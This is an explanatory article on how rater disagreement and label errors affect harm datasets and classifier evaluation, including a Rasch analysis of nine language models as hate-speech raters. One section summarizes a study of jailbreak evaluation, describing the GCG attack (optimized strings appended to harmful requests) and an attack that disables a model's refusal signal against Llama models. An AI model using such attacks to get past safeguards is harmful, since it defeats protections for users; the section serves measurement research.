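Before adjusting a rater's scores, a dataset builder may want to check whether those scores track severity at all. The Google study *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) calls this responsiveness to severity and measures it without placing all raters on a common scale. The method first requires a yes/no reference label for whether each text or image is unsafe. These labels can come from trained raters who follow guidelines, or from the crowd, excluding the rater or group being evaluated.

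The first measure is about whether texts with higher scores are reliably more likely to be unsafe. Here are two hypothetical raters who score texts from 0 to 4.

| Score given | First rater: share unsafe | Second rater: share unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 45% | 38% |
| 3 | 70% | 42% |
| 4 | 90% | 41% |

For every pair of scores, the measure takes the unsafe share at the higher score and subtracts the largest share at or below the lower score. It then divides the sum of these differences by the largest possible total, which is 6 on this scale. The first rater gets 0.73 and the second 0.24. The second rater separates 0 from the other scores, but uses 4 in a way that means no more than 1.

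The second measure is the probability that the rater gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties count as failures, so a rater who uses only two points on the scale does worse than one who makes the same distinctions using five. Mishra and colleagues combine the two measures with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to groups defined by combined traits, such as ethnicity, age and gender, using the AI-generated images from *Whose View of Safety?*. With the trained raters as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest values on the first measure, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. With the crowd as the reference, Black groups had the lowest values on both measures. The scores the groups gave were the same in both analyses, so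 a low value can reflect the choice of reference as much as the quality of the ratings. They therefore warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

They also criticize single-scale models for treating differences in perception as error. This objection applies to the Rasch model when raters disagree about the order of texts, although its fit statistics would at least reveal a problem. Using a single reference has much the same effect, because a minority that judges harm differently from most people will appear unresponsive when compared with everyone else's ratings. The method also assumes that severity has one dimension and that a rater's scores tend to rise with it. A person who considers sexual images harmless and violent ones very harmful could have a low value despite judging carefully, unless the researchers analyze the two kinds of content separately.

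### Nine language models on a human scale

*Rating the Raters* applies the Rasch model to nine language models available in the spring of 2026, which answered the ten questions from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. For one analysis, the researchers fixed the comments' severity and the items' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the language models' thresholds and response steps. The last column of the table converts each threshold into the chance that the model answers "yes" where a rater with a threshold of 0 would have a 50% chance of doing so.

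| Model | Threshold (logits) | Chance of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% |

All nine models flagged more readily than the median human rater. Across a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52. The researchers suggest several explanations, including better judgment and changes in how companies train their models, but the correlation doesn't show which of them apply. The set also includes several versions from the same companies, so the models are not fully independent observations.

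In a second analysis, the researchers built a scale from the models' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. It ranked the comments in much the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so it could serve someone who only wants to sort comments from mild to severe. But on dehumanization, violence and genocide, a comment had to be more extreme to get a "yes" from the models than from people. These items lay further apart on the models' scale, while the milder items had similar spacing on both.

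More consistent raters generally stretch a Rasch scale, because a logit represents a fixed change in the odds and consistent raters' odds change faster. Stretching alone would also have spread out the mild items, so it can't explain the whole difference. The analysis with fixed human values supports this. All nine models were more likely to choose the hate speech label than their general thresholds predicted, and mostly less likely to report dehumanization, violence or genocide. Because the comparison is with each model's own threshold, a model could report genocide less often than predicted and still report it more often than people do.

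For example, 65% of people but only two of the nine models saw dehumanization in a comment demanding that an immigrant learn the language. About 88% of both people and models said that a comment about disabled people called for violence, but only one model said it called for genocide, compared with 75% of people. The researchers conclude that the models read the severe items more literally than people did.

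In these cases, the models may have followed the instructions better than the human raters did. The genocide item is for comments that call for the deliberate killing of a large group, which isn't the same as violence against its members. Kennedy and colleagues use the comment about the immigrant as an example of hostility, the level below dehumanization. So a difference from the human scale isn't always a model error, but it does mean that dataset builders can't replace human raters with models and keep the same cutoffs.

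### Agreement with response options out of order

The step terms in the Rasch model show whether raters use a scale's options as intended. Each step should require more severity than the one before. If an item has the options "no", "partly" and "yes", with steps of −1 and 1, and all other terms are 0, the probabilities of the three answers are 21%, 58% and 21%. With the steps reversed to 1 and −1, they become 42%, 16% and 42%. "Partly" would then not be the most likely answer at any level of severity, so raters in effect jump from "no" to "yes".

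The models' steps were out of order for dehumanization, violence and genocide, and to a lesser degree for insults and for calling a group inferior. Yet their alpha was 0.72 for dehumanization and 0.76 for violence, higher than the human figures of 0.55 and 0.70 on the reference comments. Models can agree very well if they choose the same extremes of the scale for the same comments, even if the middle options mean little. For genocide, however, alpha was lower for the models (0.55) than for people (0.64).

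Merging options is the usual remedy. Kennedy and colleagues reduced several items to yes or no because human raters had similar trouble. Disordered steps can also appear when raters rarely choose a middle option, since the estimates then depend on few answers. A dataset builder should therefore check how often raters used each option before concluding that they misunderstood it.

### Question order and target groups

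The human questionnaire runs from sentiment to hate speech, with genocide near the end. When the researchers reversed the order for the language models, most of them gave hateful ratings less readily. The effect was statistically significant for the four models with the lowest capability scores: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. It was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the next higher option fell by a factor of 1.84, which would lower a 50% chance to 35%. Earlier answers may set a standard for later ones, so a comment seems less insulting after it has been judged not to be genocidal.

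Asking each question in a separate prompt left most models' thresholds within 0.2 logits of their original values. But MiniMax M2.5's threshold fell from −0.40 to −1.03, which nearly doubles the odds of a higher answer. A builder who adjusts for a model's threshold should therefore estimate it with the same prompt they will use to label the dataset.

The researchers also tested whether the models' thresholds changed with the group a comment targeted. Of the 126 combinations of nine models and 14 groups, 82 showed a significant difference, far more than chance would produce. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall thresholds predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. The more capable models also tended to flag comments about Black people less readily, while the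 less capable ones all flagged them more readily.

These differences are measured against how severe the human raters found the same comments, so they don't show which ratings are fair. Those raters were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and over 80% were white. If they underestimated the hostility of comments about Muslims, models that judged the comments correctly would appear too ready to flag them. The Rasch analysis can show that people and models respond differently to a target group, but a builder would need other evidence, such as ratings from many members of that group, to decide whose ratings to adjust.

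## What label choices do to classifiers and test results

Most people who use a harm dataset train a classifier on its labels or test one against them, and never look at the individual ratings. Errors in the labels therefore affect what the classifier learns or the score it gets.

### Rare harm and small errors

Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are harmful. Raters catch 90% of the harmful texts and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones, so they label 90 harmful and 99 harmless texts as harmful. More than half of these 189 positive labels are wrong, even though the raters labeled 98.9% of the texts correctly. If half the texts were harmful, about 1% of the same raters' positive labels would be wrong.

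These labels also make a good classifier look bad. A flawless classifier would flag the 100 harmful texts and match 90 of the 189 positive labels. Its measured recall (the share of positive labels it finds) would be 48%, and its precision (the share of its flags that match positive labels) would be 90%. Its measured accuracy would be 98.9%, hardly better than the 98.1% for a program that marks every text as harmless.

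If raters make independent errors, a majority vote of three would catch 97 of the harmful texts and leave about three false flags. A cheaper option is to have a second rater read only the 189 flagged texts and to keep the flags on which both agree. On average, this would leave 81 correct flags and one false flag, losing nine more harmful texts. Neither method removes errors that raters share.

### Eight evaluators and the same responses

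Researchers who test chatbots by attacking them usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on such tests. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that judged the responses.

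Wan and colleagues then ran eight evaluators from these papers on the same responses. They attacked two older open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 520 harmful requests. One attack, GCG, adds a computer-optimized string of text to each request. The first author labeled all 1,040 responses to this attack and judged 48 of the attacks successful. The table compares the evaluators with those labels.

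| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
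| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Successful attempts were rare, so a few false alarms made up a large share of the flags. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 2% of the unsuccessful attempts, but these were 31% of its flags. Misses and false alarms can also cancel out, which makes the overall success rate look accurate. GPT-4o, given a scale but no criteria, missed 16 successes and raised 16 false alarms, so its success rate exactly matched the overall human rate even though a third of its flags were wrong.

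Human labels showed little difference in robustness between Llama-3 and Llama-2, but the HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look more robust and OpenAI Moderation made it look less robust. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 of Llama-3's responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses. The phrase list identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. OpenAI Moderation was given only the response, and it flagged refusals that mentioned a bomb. These flags look like errors, but other disagreements reflect different criteria. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, Llama Guard 3 flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as a parody.

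The success rate also depended on the cutoff. On the 1-to-5 scale without criteria, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. On the 0-to-10 scale, different cutoffs gave rates between 5.6% and 6.2%, because most scores were near 0 or 10.

The reversed ranking is the least certain of these results. The gap between the models under the HarmBench classifier was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the models' scores were within one point of each other under the other six evaluators. A second attack, which disables the model's internal signal for refusal, scored far higher than GCG under all eight. The choice of evaluator is therefore most likely to matter when differences are small.

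The human labels come from one person, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round, and nobody labeled the responses to the second attack. All the requests were in English and came from one dataset. The four GPT-4o prompts differ in several ways, so the effect of adding criteria is uncertain. Wan and colleagues left the list of harm categories out of Llama Guard 3's prompt, which may have affected its answers.

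### The ceiling that labels set

Imagine a classifier that always gives the answer most people in a large population would give. If three independent raters each match that answer with probability p, their majority vote matches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so the perfect classifier would score 89.6% when tested against the vote of three raters. It would score 80% against a single rater and 94.2% against the vote of five.

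The ceiling is lower if some texts are harder than others. Suppose raters always match the population's majority on half the texts and match it 60% of the time on the rest. Their average agreement is still 80%, but the majority vote of three raters matches the population's majority on only 82.4% of the texts. Adding raters improves the labels only for the harder half.

Label errors also make differences between classifiers look smaller. If the labels are right 89.6% of the time and a classifier's errors are unrelated to the label errors, two classifiers with true accuracies of 95% and 90% would score 85.6% and 81.7%. A classifier that has learned the raters' shared habits can even score higher than a more accurate one. Relabeling the test set can reveal part of this problem. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), a study of images,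 measured accuracy was about 3% higher with new human labels than with the original ones.

### Counting everyone's answer

The calculation above assumes that the majority's answer is correct. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, asked instead how many individual raters would agree with a classifier's decision. To exclude slips, they compared each decision with a rater's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly.

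They estimated slips from cases in which the same person had rated the same text twice. If a rater departs from their primary label with probability p, two of their answers differ with probability

r = 2p(1 − p).

The researchers used a release of Civil Comments with 100,696 such repeated ratings. In one group of comments, where just under 60% of raters had chosen "toxic", repeated answers differed 29.1% of the time, which gives p = 0.176. The adjusted share of raters who consider a text toxic is

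(observed share − p) ÷ (1 − 2p).

A 60/40 split thus becomes about 65/35. Gordon and colleagues drew test labels from the adjusted shares and tested two classifiers against them, a hypothetical one that always gives the majority label and a neural network of a kind popular at the time. ROC AUC in the table is the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half.

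| Classifier | Tested against | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority label | Majority labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Always gives the majority label | Adjusted individual labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Neural network | Majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Neural network | Adjusted individual labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

The recall of 0.494 means that about half of the individual "toxic" judgments were about comments that the majority had judged non-toxic. No classifier can agree with both those raters and the majority. On a test of word meanings, where people rarely disagree, the imaginary classifier's accuracy stayed at 99.7%.

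The adjusted accuracy is the highest that any classifier could achieve, but the adjusted ROC AUC is not, although Gordon and colleagues describe both that way. Their imaginary classifier gave only yes/no answers, so it ranked a comment that 40% of raters found toxic equally with one that nobody did. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of raters who found them toxic would get a higher ROC AUC.

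The adjustment seems to remove only some of the slips. In a test on 577 comments that at least one person had rated three or more times, it closed 27% of the gap in accuracy between ordinary ratings and primary labels, and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC. So the adjusted scores are probably still somewhat too low. But even a perfect adjustment would leave a large drop if people really do disagree about toxicity.

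### Training on individual ratings

A classifier trained on majority labels learns that a text with a 3–2 vote is just as certainly harmful as one with a 5–0 vote. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this forces models into false confidence. Soft-label training avoids the problem by minimizing

loss = −Σ sₖ log qₖ,

where sₖ is the share of raters who chose label k and qₖ is the probability the model assigns to it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the raters' shares. A builder can also use each rating as a separate training example. If every text has the same number of ratings, the average loss is identical. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a study from the previous year in which these two simple methods did better than more complex ones.

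A third method is to predict each rater's answers separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with about three ratings per post from a pool of 18 people. The model made one prediction for each of the 18 raters. A majority vote of these predictions had an F1 score of 59.5 against the raters' majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels.

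This gain is about twice the one from relabeling WildGuardMix, but raising the majority-label model's cutoff might have closed some of the gap. That model flagged about 39% more posts than the raters had, while the other model flagged about the right number. On six emotion labels from another dataset, predicting raters separately did better for two emotions and worse for four. When Davani and colleagues kept only raters with more than 1,000 ratings, this method did better for four and worse for two, but the scores still largely overlapped.

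The separate predictions were more useful for flagging likely errors. The variance of the 18 predicted answers, which can't exceed 0.25, averaged 0.170 when the model was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. A platform could send high-variance posts to human moderators. But it may not need to predict each rater's answer separately, because a simpler model trained directly on the amount of disagreement predicted disagreement about as well.

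Muhumuza and colleagues found no gain in accuracy when they compared three training methods on HateXplain.

| Training labels | All posts | Unanimous posts | Disputed posts | Average confidence in errors at the hateful/offensive line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 69.1% | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Individual raters | 68.8% | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

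They conclude that better training cannot make up for what majority voting discards. However, even a perfect classifier would score lower on disputed posts. With a yes/no label and three raters who each match the population's majority 80% of the time, the vote is right on 98.5% of unanimous posts but only 80% of disputed ones, so a perfect classifier would show a gap of more than 18 points. HateXplain has three labels, so these figures don't apply exactly, but much of its 22-point gap could come from the test labels. The lower confidence in errors is encouraging, although a model less confident about everything would show the same result.

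In the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, systems predicted either the share of raters who chose each label or the answers of individual raters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for four datasets, none of them about harm. On the irony dataset, the winning system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. No other system was significantly better than that guess. The winner's predictions of the share of raters who found a text ironic were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for a constant guess.

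Across the four datasets, the three best systems first predicted each rater's answer and then calculated the share of raters who gave each answer. Examples of a rater's earlier answers helped the winning system a great deal, but demographic traits hardly helped. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new raters.

Predicting each rater's answers separately also takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of raters, many of whom rated only a few texts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that grouping raters by how often they agree and predicting each group's answers worked better than using majority labels or predicting each rater separately.

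### The system still has to decide

A platform must decide whether to remove a comment even when raters disagree about it. Gordon and colleagues argue that a model could perfectly predict the share of raters who choose each label and still lead to decisions that many users reject. A yes/no answer also describes divided opinion poorly, which is partly why a safety model's yes/no answers predicted the PluriHarms ratings worse than random numbers did.

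The objection is correct, but the shares can still improve the decision. Suppose a platform considers leaving a harmful comment up three times as bad as removing a harmless one. If it treats the share q of raters who call a comment harmful as the probability that it is, removal is the better choice when

3q > 1 − q,

or when q is above 25%. A model trained on majority labels learns to separate comments at 50%, and its scores may not show which of the others are above 25%. A model that predicts the shares well lets the platform choose a cutoff for each use, such as a low one for sending comments to a moderator and a high one for banning accounts.

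The platform also has to choose whose ratings count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the classifier's user make this choice explicit by specifying a jury of raters. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, content moderators chose juries more diverse than the full pool of raters, and using these juries changed 14% of toxicity decisions. This suggests that the choice of raters affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) take a narrower approach and predict how members of the group a text targets would rate it.

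### What others need to check a dataset

Most of these methods and tests require individual ratings. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of release. Some dataset builders publish one label per text, and others publish the share of raters who chose each label. Some publish every rating with an anonymous rater identifier, and a few of these also include information about the raters' backgrounds.

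Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well majority labels represented individual raters. For disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. In a sentiment dataset, the average kappa was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters. This difference is small compared with the variation within each group. Its p-value of 0.03 may also be too low, because the test appears to use about 2,390 observations, while the dataset has only 1,481 raters.

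To let others repeat the checks described so far, a release should contain the following.

| Part of the release | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Every rating, with a random identifier for each rater | Recalculating agreement, estimating rater thresholds and trying other cutoffs |
| Repeated ratings of the same text by the same person | Measuring how consistent raters are |
| Each text's probability of selection | Estimating prevalence in the original pool |
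| Full instructions, plus the prompt and version of any language model | Relabeling texts under the same conditions |
| The aggregation rule, including ties and excluded raters | Reproducing the published labels |

Vote shares alone can't replace the first item, because they don't show which rater cast each vote. In RedCode, the corpus of coding prompts, only the identifiers can show whether a single model cast all 60 dissenting votes. The aggregation rule also has to be precise. Prabhakaran and colleagues define the majority label as the one chosen by at least half of the raters, but in a 2–2 tie both labels meet that definition.

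The main objection to releasing individual ratings is privacy. Someone who rates hundreds of posts about race or religion reveals a good deal about their own opinions. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) mentions that researchers identified people in movie ratings released by Netflix. Raters who explain their answers in writing could also reveal who they are. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used language models with web search to link six of 24 published interviews with scientists to specific publications.

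*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that random identifiers usually carry little risk, but it is discussing professionals who label medical data, and opinions about hate speech are more sensitive. Detailed background information is probably a greater danger than the identifiers. Five racial groups, three age groups, two genders and four levels of education make 120 possible combinations. If 100 raters were spread over them at random, about 44% would be the only person with their combination. A colleague who knew that one of them had taken part could then find all of that person's ratings.

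Much of the analysis doesn't need information about raters' backgrounds. The method in *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) models raters' preferences from identifiers alone. Orlikowski and colleagues note that larger pools of raters may offer more privacy, but only if researchers combine the individual predictions effectively. A dataset builder can reasonably publish ratings under new random identifiers, with the raters' consent, and share broad background categories only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Outsiders could then check agreement and consistency freely, but would need permission to study differences between groups.
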